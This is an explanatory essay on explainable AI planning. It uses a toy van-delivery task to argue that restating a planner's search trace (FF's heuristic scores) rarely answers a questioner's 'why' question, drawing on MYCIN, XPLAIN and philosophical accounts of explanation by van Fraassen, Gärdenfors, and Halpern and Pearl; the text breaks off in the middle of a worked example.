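# What counts as an explanation of an AI system's decision: a planner's internal steps and what a questioner wants to know

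## What a planner does and what people ask it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops planners, programs that work out in advance a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Engineers have applied planners to drilling, electricity networks and inspection missions by underwater robots. Often a person has to approve the plan or work alongside the machine that carries it out, and that person will eventually see a step that looks odd and ask the system why it is there.

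A planner can keep a full record of its calculations, and a programmer could have it print that record in plain English as an explanation. The system could also base its reply on the description of the world it works from, which covers the roads, the machines and the limits on what each machine can do. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies how systems can account for their decisions to people, have had to ask which of these a person wants to hear about, and the answer depends on how planners work.

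### States, actions and plans

The simplest formal version of planning goes back to 1971, and Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, set it out compactly. A state is a finite set of facts, such as "van A is at the depot". Any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has three lists. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it. Its effects come in two lists, the facts it makes true (the add list) and the facts it makes false (the delete list). If every precondition of an action *o* holds in a state *S*, performing the action gives a new state:

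Result(*S*, *o*) = (*S* ∪ add(*o*)) \ del(*o*)

An action changes the state by adding and deleting facts. It is available only in states that contain all its preconditions. A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of available actions and a goal, which is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state containing every fact in the goal.

Most tasks have many plans, so planners also need a way to rank them. In Nau's textbook treatment, *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (2025), each action has a cost, which may represent money, time or something else and defaults to 1. An optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost. Where actions can run in parallel, a common alternative is the makespan, which *Improving Heuristics Through Relaxed Search* (2011) defines as the total execution time of the plan.

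In a small delivery problem called the van task, vans A and B and a parcel start at a depot, and the goal is to get the parcel to the customer's address. The customer is one leg away over a bridge, or four legs away by the ring road. Only A is light enough for the bridge. Loading the parcel, driving one leg and unloading the parcel each cost 1. The preconditions of the action "drive A over the bridge" are that A is at the depot and that A is light enough. The action adds the fact that A is at the customer's address and deletes the fact that A is at the depot. No state contains the fact that B is light enough, so B can never use the bridge.

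The best plan is to load the parcel into A, cross the bridge and unload, at a cost of 3. The best plan in which B delivers is to load the parcel, drive four legs of the ring road and unload, at a cost of 6. If each action takes ten minutes, the makespans are 30 and 60 minutes. Makespan is no longer proportional to cost when the vans work at the same time. If A and B each delivered a parcel and started together, the costs would add up to 9, but the makespan would still be 60 minutes, the length of the slower trip.

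### Searching for a plan

A planner can find such a plan by search. It begins at the starting state, works out which states the available actions lead to, picks one, and repeats the process until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. The van task is small enough for a program to examine completely. Suppose the ring road has three stops between depot and customer, both roads run both ways, and the vans can load and unload anywhere. Each van can then be in five places and the parcel in seven (the five places, or inside either van), which makes 5 × 5 × 7 = 175 states. With ten vans and ten parcels on the same map, there are more than five billion billion states. Planning belongs to a class of problems (the PSPACE-complete ones) for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so a planner for real tasks has to limit which states it examines.

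The planner guides its search with a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. One widely used heuristic is based on delete relaxation, which Helmert (2026) teaches in *Automated Planning*. The planner ignores every delete list, so actions never undo anything, and solves the easier task that remains. In that task, a van that has crossed the bridge is at the customer's and also still at the depot. A plan for the easier task is called a relaxed plan, and the number of actions in it serves as the estimate. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that a program can find a relaxed plan in time polynomial in the size of the task, which matters because it must find a new one for every state it considers. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is much harder, so their planner FF, the most successful automatic entrant in the 2000 planning competition, uses a reasonably short one.

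In the van task the estimate for the starting state is 3, which happens to be exactly right. Five first actions are possible, and FF's method scores the states they lead to as follows.

| First action | Estimated distance to the goal afterwards | Actual cost still to come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load the parcel into A | 2 | 2 |
| Load the parcel into B | 4 | 4 |
| Drive A over the bridge, empty | 3 | 4 |
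| Drive A one leg along the ring road, empty | 4 | 4 |
| Drive B one leg along the ring road, empty | 3 | 3 |

The estimate of 4 for loading B is correct. Delivering with B would take five more actions, but the shortest plan from that state is to take the parcel out of B again and send it with A. Only the third row's estimate is wrong. A needs four actions there: drive back for the parcel, load it, cross again and unload. In the relaxed task, A still counts as being at the customer's address after driving back, so the estimate omits the second crossing.

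FF searches greedily. It looks for a state with a better estimate than the current one, moves there and does not backtrack. Only loading A brings the estimate below 3, so FF loads A. The search trace is the record of the states FF examined and the scores it gave them.

### The task and the algorithm

Nothing in that table is part of the task. The task model, which is the description a planner receives, contains the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. It includes the weight limit on the bridge, but the score of 4 for loading B comes from FF's method. A different planner may score the same state differently. HSP, a predecessor of FF, also ignores delete lists, but it estimates the distance to each goal separately and adds the results. Hoffmann and Nebel give a three-action example in which two goals share a preliminary step. FF correctly estimates three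 actions, while HSP estimates four because it counts the shared step twice.

Planning researchers deliberately keep the model of a task separate from the method of searching for a plan. Since 1998 they have written most task models in a common language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), whose originator, Drew McDermott, had the maxim "physics, not advice". In *PDDL2.1*, which extends the language to time and numbers, Fox and Long (2011) took him to mean that a model should describe how the world behaves and leave out any hints about how to search. They concede that no model is pure physics, since every model simplifies. PDDL also separates the general behaviour of a domain (how vans drive and load) from the particular problem (these two vans, this bridge). The metric for comparing plans is part of the problem, and Fox and Long point out that the same start and goal can have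 entirely different best plans under different metrics.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey of the field, put the division into one line of notation:

𝔸 : Π × τ ↦ π

The algorithm 𝔸 takes a task Π and a required property τ, such as optimality of the plan, and returns a plan π. An explanation of the plan can be about the steps inside 𝔸, the contents of Π, or features of π itself. A person can know one of these well and another not at all. For example, a dispatcher at the depot may know every van and road without having heard of a relaxed plan.

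### A claim about requests for explanation

In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for a research programme on explainable AI. The call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), was mainly about machine learning and concerned end users who depend on a system's decisions and therefore need to understand the rationale for them. Early AI systems had reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and their explanations were based on a trace of their inference steps. Learned systems worked better but produced nothing as readable. The programme manager's slides for the applicants' briefing a day later, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), listed what a user would want to ask, starting with "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" and going on to when the system succeeds, when it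 fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error.

In *Explainable Planning*, a paper for a workshop on explainable AI, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) of King's College London argued that planners are well placed to be explained, since they work from models that people can read and their programmers understand how they reach each choice. But they cautioned that a well-understood method can still produce results that are hard to explain without an appeal to authority, as happens with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Magazzeni later wrote in a set of slides, *Model-Based Reasoning for Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, that "White-Box AI needs to be explained as well!"

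Fox and colleagues wrote that people who ask for an explanation generally do not want the algorithm's steps rewritten in natural language. They described such a request as "an attempt to uncover a piece of knowledge" that the questioner lacks and believes the system must have. On this view, the value of an answer depends on who is asking. A dispatcher who has never heard of the weight limit and one who helped to set it may ask about van A in the same words and need different replies.

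Fox and colleagues also distinguished their subject from plan explanation, an older one that helps people make sense of a plan. Plan explanation turns a planner's output into readable language or describes how one step prepares for another. An example from the van task is "The parcel goes into A so that A can carry it over the bridge." A dispatcher could follow all three steps and still wonder why the planner had not chosen B, which is the kind of question Fox and colleagues wanted to address.

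### Six questions

They listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer. The examples here are from the van task.

1. *Why did you do that?* "Why did you load the parcel into A?"
2. *Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done?* "Why didn't you load it into B?"
3. *Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?* "Why is it cheaper to send A than B?"
4. *Why can't you do that?* "A is in the garage and the ring road is closed. Why is there no way to deliver?"
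5. *Why do I need to replan at this point?* "The parcel is already in A. Why is the plan no longer any good?"
6. *Why do I not need to replan at this point?* "Loading took twice as long as it should have. Why carry on regardless?"

The first question, why the planner chose a step, is the hardest to interpret. In a long plan, the questioner may not see which later action the step makes possible, and naming that action is enough. This is unlikely in a plan of three steps, and Fox and colleagues suspected that people who ask the first question usually mean the second, why the planner didn't choose another action they had in mind. To answer the second, the system must also guess by what measure the person is comparing the two plans, because one may be longer and the other more expensive. The third question names the measure. If the planner used a different one, saying so is a fair answer, provided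 its plan is better by the measure it used.

The fourth question arises when there is no plan to discuss. A planner's failure to find a plan does not prove that none exists. A program can sometimes prove this by exhausting the possibilities, but Fox and colleagues thought it extremely challenging to turn the result into a short argument that a person could follow.

The last two questions arise while a person or machine is carrying out the plan. In one of the paper's cases, an autonomous underwater vehicle was on an inspection mission. At time 215 in the plan, while observing an inspection point, it detected that two waypoints further along its route were not connected after all. Its control software kept a list of the facts on which the remaining actions relied, including this connection, which an action due at time 401 needed. The software could therefore report which action would fail and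 which fact had changed, long before the vehicle got there. The sixth question arises when the world has departed from expectation, or seems to have, but the plan still works.

The six questions came from the researchers' own reflection, but there is some evidence on what people ask when they are free to choose. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" and 5 were "how". The sample was small, and the hypothesis under test concerned people who already know the task model well. The same researchers recalled that when a planner took over control of drilling, its users at first asked mostly about the model in general, to check that it was correct, and asked about particular actions only after they had come to trust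 it. Lay people may have trouble asking questions at all. When Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study of a planning assistant for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, participants often struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so the researchers added a component that suggests some.

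## Why restating the algorithm's steps does not answer the question

Suppose the dispatcher asks FF why it loaded the parcel into van A, and the program prints the relevant part of its search trace in English: "Loading A gave a state with a relaxed plan of length 2. Loading B gave a state with a relaxed plan of length 4. I took the lower number." This is accurate, but the dispatcher still doesn't know what is wrong with van B.

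Fox and colleagues dismissed answers of this kind in a few lines. With the missing steps filled in, their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who ask why a system did something want a piece of knowledge that they lack and believe the system has.
2. An answer supplies it only if they can understand the terms, did not already know what the answer tells them, and can use it to separate the actual reason from other reasons they think possible.
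3. For someone who knows the task but not the algorithm, a recital of the algorithm's steps usually fails at least one of these conditions.
4. So the recital usually does not answer the question.

Fox and colleagues wrote about unsuitable vocabulary and about stating the obvious. They did not mention that an explanation should also rule out rival reasons, but this follows from their view that a request for explanation is a request for missing knowledge. Someone who lacks that knowledge has several possibilities in mind, and an answer that fits all of them does not help. Restating the algorithm's steps therefore usually fails to answer the question, though some people, such as a programmer hunting for a bug in the planner FF, do want the steps.

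### Jargon, the obvious and rival reasons

A dispatcher won't understand the term "relaxed plan", but this is the easiest failure to fix because a colleague could explain the term in a minute.

The program could also avoid the term and replace "I took the state with the lower number" with "because it got me closer to the goal". Fox and colleagues chose this second answer as their example of stating the obvious. The dispatcher can now follow the answer but already knew it, and FF could give it for every action in every plan it makes.

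How informative such an answer is depends on the listener. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis discussed a doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. Lewis thought even this gave some information, since it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and the merchants who sell it sneak in and administer a real sleeping drug. Similarly, "it got me closer to the goal" rules out the possibility that FF picks vans at random. A dispatcher who had suspected this would learn something, but most would not, because the answer was true in every situation they had considered possible.

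Suppose the dispatcher has had the minute's lesson and also hears the two scores. The scores are new to the dispatcher and easy to understand. But the dispatcher still can't tell from them whether B is too heavy for the bridge, too tall, or lacks a permit, because FF's scores would be 2 and 4 in each case.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, offer a way to measure what is missing. They model a listener who has to choose an action without knowing which of several situations is the real one. An explanation is good to the extent that it improves the listener's choice:

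goodness = reward from the choice made after hearing it − reward from the choice made without it

Both rewards are the ones the listener would get in the real situation. Suppose the dispatcher thinks a weight limit and a missing permit are equally likely, and is deciding whether to spend £20 applying for a permit for B. If a permit is all that B lacks, having one will save £60, a net gain of £40. Applying gains £10 on average, so the dispatcher applies. But B is too heavy, and the £20 is wasted. If FF had replied that B was too heavy for the bridge, the dispatcher would have kept the money, so that reply has a goodness of 20. The scores have a goodness of 0, because they are equally likely under both possibilities and would not have changed the decision.

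In the full model, a speaker also considers how much effort a message takes to produce and understand, which increases with its length and obscurity. A trace can therefore be a poor choice even when it contains something useful, if the listener has to work to find it.

### The same trace with a different reason

The score of 4 for loading B is misleading in another way. It counts the actions needed to unload B and send A instead, but the dispatcher may well take it for the length of B's journey, especially as the ring road also has four legs. If the ring road had forty legs, delivering with B would take 42 actions instead of 6, and the score would still be 4. Fox and colleagues argued more generally that showing someone a difference in heuristic values is not a valid explanation unless the program first translates it into something more informative.

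If a permit that only A holds replaces the weight limit, the precondition "the van is light enough" becomes "the van has a permit" in the task model, and the starting state includes A's permit. Each van can do exactly what it could before. FF examines the same states in the same order and gives them the same scores.

The two traces differ only in the name of one fact. A full printout of every state would include that name, but it would appear in every state among the positions of the vans and the parcel, with nothing to mark it as the fact that mattered. Yet the dispatcher needs a different answer in each case, because filling in a form could solve one problem but not the other, which is the van's weight.

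The steps can also change while the reason stays the same. A planner with no heuristic can search outwards from the starting state, looking at every state one action away, then every state two actions away, and so on. In the van task it finds 5 states at the first distance and 11 more at the second. At the third it reaches a state in which the parcel is at the customer's address, and it returns the same plan as FF. Its trace contains no scores or relaxed plans, but the reason for using A is still that B is too heavy for the bridge.

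So the reason can change without affecting the scores, and different traces can have the same reason behind them. The dispatcher wants to know about a precondition for crossing the bridge and the cost of going round, which are both in the task model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) says that an explanation that depends on the algorithm tells someone "how" the system reached a decision, while one drawn from the model can tell them "why", in terms of the knowledge behind it.

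### MYCIN and its rules

Builders of medical programs had run into the same difficulty decades earlier. MYCIN, a program of the 1970s, advised physicians on treating infections, using if–then rules obtained from medical experts. To identify an organism, it worked backwards, looking first for rules that could identify it and then for the facts those rules needed. It asked the physician for a fact only when it had no other way to get it.

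A physician using MYCIN could reply to any of its questions by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, then shows the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN shows the rule for which it needs the category.

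Scott and colleagues reasoned that if the rules adequately show why the program took an action, printing them in English is a sufficient explanation. This was easy to do because every rule was built from a library of 60 elements, each with an English template.

William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, describes his attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic that settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN contained none of this information and could apply the rule without it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled puzzling over the rule in 1975 because he knew what all the words meant but could not see why it was correct.

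The missing reasons matter most when circumstances are unusual. If an infection may kill a child, a doctor has a basis for breaking the rule only if they know it is there to protect the child's teeth.

Clancey found that MYCIN also lacked an account of its own strategy. In one rule linking alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis, the author had put a clause requiring the patient to be over 17 before the clause about drinking. This order spared the physician from being asked whether a small child was an alcoholic, but nothing in the program recorded that purpose. In other cases the order had no purpose, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer was that the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

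Clancey addressed this second gap by rebuilding the system as NEOMYCIN, which stated its strategy separately in general terms, such as considering common causes of a disease before unusual ones. To explain the reasons behind the rules, he described a small program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program explained the alcoholism rule by printing that alcoholism gives organisms from the mouth and throat access to the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

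### Keeping the reasons

William Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, addressed a similar gap in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program. Digitalis is a heart drug that is poisonous at doses close to the helpful ones. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some wanted to know how the program had calculated something, some did not understand what it was asking them, and others wanted to know why its advice was sensible. One asked why the program wanted to reduce the dose temporarily, and Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. He did not formally analyze the questions, so the trials are evidence that people ask for such reasons, but they don't establish how often.

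The old program generated explanations by translating its code and the record of its steps into English, which kept them consistent with what the program did. But when it described how it had checked a patient's thyroid function, it printed that it had set "the factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67 and added myxedema, a thyroid condition, to "the reasons of reduction". Much of this was bookkeeping that a physician would do without thinking. The printout only implied that the dose would go down and gave no medical reason for it.

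Swartout compared such programs to someone baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there. The Digitalis Advisor could run without the medical reasons its programmers had needed to write it. Swartout therefore had another program, XPLAIN, write the advisor and record how it did so. XPLAIN started with medical facts and, separately, general principles for treatment. One fact was that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. One principle was to give less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that adds to the drug's dangers.

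XPLAIN searched the facts for conditions that fitted this principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, wrote a check for each into the advisor and stored the match. So when the advisor asked for a patient's potassium level and the physician typed "why?", it could print the chain from low potassium to the dangerous rhythm and add that it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. The explanation for the next question, about calcium, was shorter and noted the similarity to potassium, because the program had recorded what it had already told the physician.

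A planner's task model is more like XPLAIN's facts than MYCIN's rules. The convention of "physics, not advice" keeps search hints out of the model, whereas MYCIN's clause about age was a hint about what to ask, written as if it were a medical condition. FF therefore has the weight limit as a fact about the task. But no model includes a reason for every fact it contains. If the dispatcher asks why the bridge has a weight limit, FF cannot answer, just as MYCIN could not explain its rule about tetracycline.

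In *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues describe how explanations in these medical and other expert systems moved from traces to accounts of strategy, and then to attempts to work out what the user does and does not know. Wick and Thompson, in *Reconstructive Explanation*, moved furthest from the trace, which they considered suitable for the engineers who maintain a system. For everyone else, they argued, a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning and add information, which makes explaining a separate problem to solve.

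### Whether any other answer is just a story

FF loaded A because one number was lower than another. If a separate procedure then composes an answer about bridges and ring roads, one could object that the answer may be helpful but looks like a story made up afterwards. The van task partly supports this objection. A natural reply to the dispatcher is that B is too heavy for the bridge and that going round would cost 6 instead of 3, but FF never calculated the 6 or considered B's journey to the customer.

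One reply is that the same decision has true explanations at several levels. Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, which is always enormous. An icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver may all be causes of a car crash, and people who each call a different one "the cause" need not be disagreeing, since they are interested in different parts of the same history. The information can also be specific or abstract. Someone can correctly describe a process as a case of feedback without knowing what its parts are.

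The weight limit helped cause FF's choice. B is too heavy to be driven over the bridge, so the relaxed plan after loading B has four actions. Anyone can check this by making B light enough for the bridge in the model and running FF again. The score for loading B would fall from 4 to 2, the same as the score for loading A. The limit affected the choice through the scores, so an answer that mentions the limit is compatible with one that mentions the scores.

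If only the lowest level counted as an explanation, the search trace would not count either, because FF's scores result from machine instructions, which result from electric currents in a chip. Clancey noticed the same regress in medicine, where justifying the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied well before that, once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know why anyone would want to avoid that.

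Clancey also found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. A doctor may refuse to give a child tetracycline without thinking about teeth. The damage the drug does to teeth still explains the refusal, because it is the reason doctors are trained not to give it to children.

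Unlike the steps, the higher level also shows that any planner that finds the cheapest plan for the van task has to load A, whatever its method. Chakraborti and colleagues observed in their survey that, given the model, people can evaluate a plan's properties independently of how the planner found it. For example, a dispatcher can check that 3 is less than 6 without trusting FF or knowing how it works.

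This defence covers only true answers. Teachers used to tell medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey reported that research had discredited this explanation, though it remained useful for remembering the rule. The explanation is a story in the objector's sense, and calling it higher-level would not make it true.

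An answer can also be true of the task without being faithful, which means accurately describing how the system reached its decision. "Going round would cost 6" is a good argument for the plan, but "I chose A after comparing the two journeys" is false because FF made no such comparison. XPLAIN had an advantage because its justifications came from a record of how the advisor was written. However, Clancey later came to regard a rule's justification as a record of why people designed it that way, rather than as objective proof that the rule was correct. He pointed out that people can find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change.

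Sometimes the task contains no reason for the planner's choice. If engineers strengthen the bridge so that both vans can use it, both first moves score 2 and FF loads whichever van it tries first. The only true answer to "Why A and not B?" is then the order in which FF tried them, as with MYCIN's rule numbers. Similarly, a misleading score can explain why a greedy planner chose an inefficient plan, but the task does not justify that choice.

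When a planner finds no plan, even experts may be unsure whether the task has no solution or the search failed to find one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as movement. Planning for these systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can determine for every task whether a plan exists. An explanation that attributes the failure to the task is correct only if the task has no solution.

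The idea of levels also does not determine which true answer to give. The weight limit, the length of the ring road and the lack of a third van are all part of the causal history of loading A, and for Lewis, the choice among such causes depends on the asker's purposes. A dispatcher who helped set the weight limit already knows about it, but may not know how far B would have to drive to avoid the bridge.

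## Explanation as knowledge the questioner lacks

Fox and colleagues' description of a request for explanation suggests choosing, from the true answers, one that tells people what they don't yet know. They stated the idea in one sentence without defining it further. Philosophers had been working on more exact versions since the 1960s, and one later version is precise enough to apply to the van task.

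### Answers to why-questions

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim began their classic 1948 account of scientific explanation by claiming that explaining something amounts to answering a why-question. But as Sintonen points out in *Explanation*, questions played no part in their formal definition. Under that definition, an explanation derives the fact being explained from a law of nature and other facts.

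Some derivations of this kind explain nothing. If a taut 50-foot wire runs from the top of a pole to a point on the ground 30 feet from the pole's base, anyone who knows some geometry can work out that the pole is 40 feet high, but the wire is not the reason for its height.

Sylvain Bromberger tried to exclude such cases in 1966. His theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* sets out, pairs a false general rule with a true law that lists the exceptions. For example, it pairs "No gas expands" with the law that no gas expands unless its temperature rises at constant pressure, its pressure falls at constant temperature, or one of two other things happens. The correct answer to "Why did this gas expand?" is the exception that occurred. Similarly, no van has to avoid the bridge unless it is over the weight limit or lacks a permit, so the correct answer to "Why does B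 have to avoid the bridge?" is that B is over the limit.

The wire answer fails Bromberger's test because there is no suitable law about poles and wires, but Paul Teller argued in 1974 that a reworded version passes. It says that the pole is 40 feet high because a 50-foot wire *would* touch the ground 30 feet away if someone stretched it from the top. Bromberger's definition of a correct answer also doesn't mention the person asking, so the correct answer for every dispatcher is the weight limit, even for one who helped to set it.

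In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, Van Fraassen (1980) made the question central to explanation and illustrated his view with a story. A guest having tea on a terrace complains about the long shadow of a tower. The host, a chevalier, replies that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the place where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because the queen would have been 175 that year, and the height determines the length of the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the guest instead that the chevalier killed a woman he loved where the tower now stands, and that he made it tall enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love.

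The chevalier uses the tower's height to explain its shadow, and the housemaid does the reverse. According to van Fraassen, the kind of reason the questioner wants determines which fact explains the other. Someone who thinks explanations always give causes could reply that the height is explained by the chevalier's wish for a shadow, which he had before the shadow existed.

Formally, van Fraassen identified a why-question with three things:

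*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩

*P* is the topic, the fact the questioner asks about. *X* is a set of alternatives that includes *P*, and *R* is a relation of relevance that determines what kind of fact can count as a reason. An answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". It is true if *P* and *A* are true, the other alternatives are false, and *A* stands in the relation *R* to *P* and *X*. FF's scores are relevant if the questioner is a programmer looking for a bug, but not if the questioner is a dispatcher who wants to hear about roads and vans.

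This fits the examples well, but it relies entirely on *R* to determine which answers are relevant. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that the theory has no adequate way to restrict *R*. If *R* links FF's decisions to the day of the week, "because it is Tuesday" is relevant by definition. They argued that without constraints on *R*, anything can explain anything. Adding constraints would require van Fraassen to accept that theories have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, which he denied. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replied that the objection misunderstands the role of context in the theory.

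Even if Cani is right about van Fraassen, an engineer who wants a planner to answer questions can't leave relevance to the context, because the program has to select which facts to include. The description by Fox and colleagues also doesn't specify which facts are relevant. A dispatcher may not know the colour of the bridge's railings either, but that doesn't make the colour an answer to the dispatcher's question.

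### What the listener already believes

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors defined explanation in terms of the listener's beliefs. One of his examples is a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but not where Johansson worked, needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about the job would learn nothing from that and needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer.

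Gärdenfors used probabilities to describe what a listener believes. Let Pr stand for the listener's present beliefs and Pr⁻ for the beliefs they would have without knowing the fact φ that needs explaining. Then *X* explains φ if three conditions hold:

- Pr(φ) = 1, so the listener is certain of φ.
- 0 < Pr(*X*) < 1, so the listener is unsure about *X*.
- Pr⁻(φ | *X*) > Pr⁻(φ), so *X* would have made φ less surprising.

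These conditions provide part of what van Fraassen's theory lacked, because they rule out the colour of the railings, which would not make FF's choice any less surprising. But many facts reduce surprise without explaining anything. A falling barometer makes rain less surprising but does not cause it. If the depot paints all its heavy vans yellow, learning that B is yellow would make the choice of A less surprising, but repainting B would not let it cross the bridge.

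The definition also admits answers that restate the fact to be explained and add something irrelevant that the listener didn't know. To someone who has lost track of the days, "FF loaded A, and it is Tuesday" would explain why FF loaded A. The listener was unsure whether the whole statement was true, and the statement makes it certain that FF loaded A because it includes that fact. Gärdenfors later tried to build causation into his account, but he analysed causation as a kind of increase in probability.

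### Halpern and Pearl's four conditions

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, also made explanation relative to what the listener knows, but required a cause instead of an increase in probability. They describe the world with a causal model *M*, a set of variables with equations for how some depend on others. A context *u* gives the background values, and the equations determine the rest. The notation (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context.

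In the basic version, the listener knows the causal model and is unsure only about the context. Let *K* be the set of contexts the listener considers possible. Then *X* = *x* is an explanation of φ relative to *K* if it meets four conditions:

- **EX1.** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ φ for every *u* in *K*. The listener already accepts the fact that needs explaining.
- **EX2.** *X* = *x* is a sufficient cause of φ in (*M*, *u*) for every *u* in *K* where (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *X* = *x*. Wherever the proposed explanation is true, it causes the fact.
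- **EX3.** No smaller part of *X* satisfies EX2. The explanation contains nothing superfluous.
- **EX4.** (*M*, *u*) ⊨ ¬(*X* = *x*) for some *u* in *K*, and (*M*, *u*′) ⊨ *X* = *x* for some *u*′ in *K*. The listener does not already know whether the explanation is true.

Roughly, *X* is a cause of φ if φ would have been false had *X* been different. Halpern and Pearl allow the tester to hold some other variables at chosen values, because events can have more than one cause. In their example, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. Without the first match, the forest would still have burned. But if the second arsonist had dropped nothing, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match counts as a cause, and the second does for the same reason.

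### Testing answers on the van task

Suppose the dispatcher knows that B cannot use the bridge, and that the obstacle is either B's weight or a missing permit. Four variables are enough to describe the case:

- *H* = 1 if B is over the weight limit.
- *N* = 1 if B needs a permit and has none.
- *E* = 1 if loading A gives a lower estimate than loading B.
- *L* = 1 if FF loads A.

Suppose also that FF tries B first, so that B would win a tie. The equations are then:

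*E* = max(*H*, *N*) and *L* = *E*

Either obstacle gives A the lower estimate, and FF loads whichever van has the lower estimate. The dispatcher considers two contexts possible, one with *H* = 1 and *N* = 0 and the other with *H* = 0 and *N* = 1.

"B is over the limit" (*H* = 1) passes. FF loads A in both contexts, which satisfies EX1. In the only context where *H* = 1, changing *H* to 0 would open the bridge to B and lead FF to load B, so EX2 holds. The answer mentions a single fact, which leaves nothing to remove under EX3. That fact is true in one context and false in the other, as EX4 requires.

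"B lacks a permit" also meets the definition, although it is false, because the definition covers anything that would explain the fact if it were true. Halpern and Pearl note that one can easily add the requirement that an explanation hold in the actual context, and a planner that answers questions needs it.

"A had the lower estimate" (*E* = 1) fails as an explanation for a dispatcher who has seen FF load A and knows that FF goes by the estimate. For this dispatcher, *E* = 1 in both contexts, so EX4 rules the answer out. This matches the earlier complaint that such an answer states the obvious. Under the revised definition in *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024), an answer that fails only EX4 still counts as an explanation, but a trivial one.

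A dispatcher who knows that weight is the obstacle considers only one context possible. EX4 then excludes every answer, so the choice of A has no explanation for that person. Halpern and Pearl accept this consequence because such a person already knows why the thing happened. But the dispatcher who helped set the limit may know the length of every road without having added up the cost of B's trip. The total is 6 in every context because it follows from arithmetic, so under the definition the dispatcher already knows it.

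Halpern met this problem when a colleague asked him about explanations in mathematics. The number 4373 is the sum of two squares, and one explanation is that it is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. These mathematical facts hold in every ordinary causal model, so in those models nobody could learn them from an explanation. Halpern therefore lets *K* include impossible situations, such as one in which 4373 is not prime, if the listener has not ruled them out. Explanations of plans need the same allowance, because much of what people can learn from a planner follows from facts they already know but have not put together.

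### A recital that passes the test

Now suppose a newcomer to the depot has no idea how FF chooses vans. As far as the newcomer knows, FF may go by the estimate, or it may take the first van on the fleet list, which happens to be A. It is also possible that nothing keeps B off the bridge. Five situations are compatible with what the newcomer has seen:

| How FF chooses | What keeps B off the bridge | Does A have the lower estimate? |
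| --- | --- | --- |
| By the estimate | Its weight | Yes |
| By the estimate | No permit | Yes |
| From the fleet list | Its weight | Yes |
| From the fleet list | No permit | Yes |
| From the fleet list | Nothing | No |

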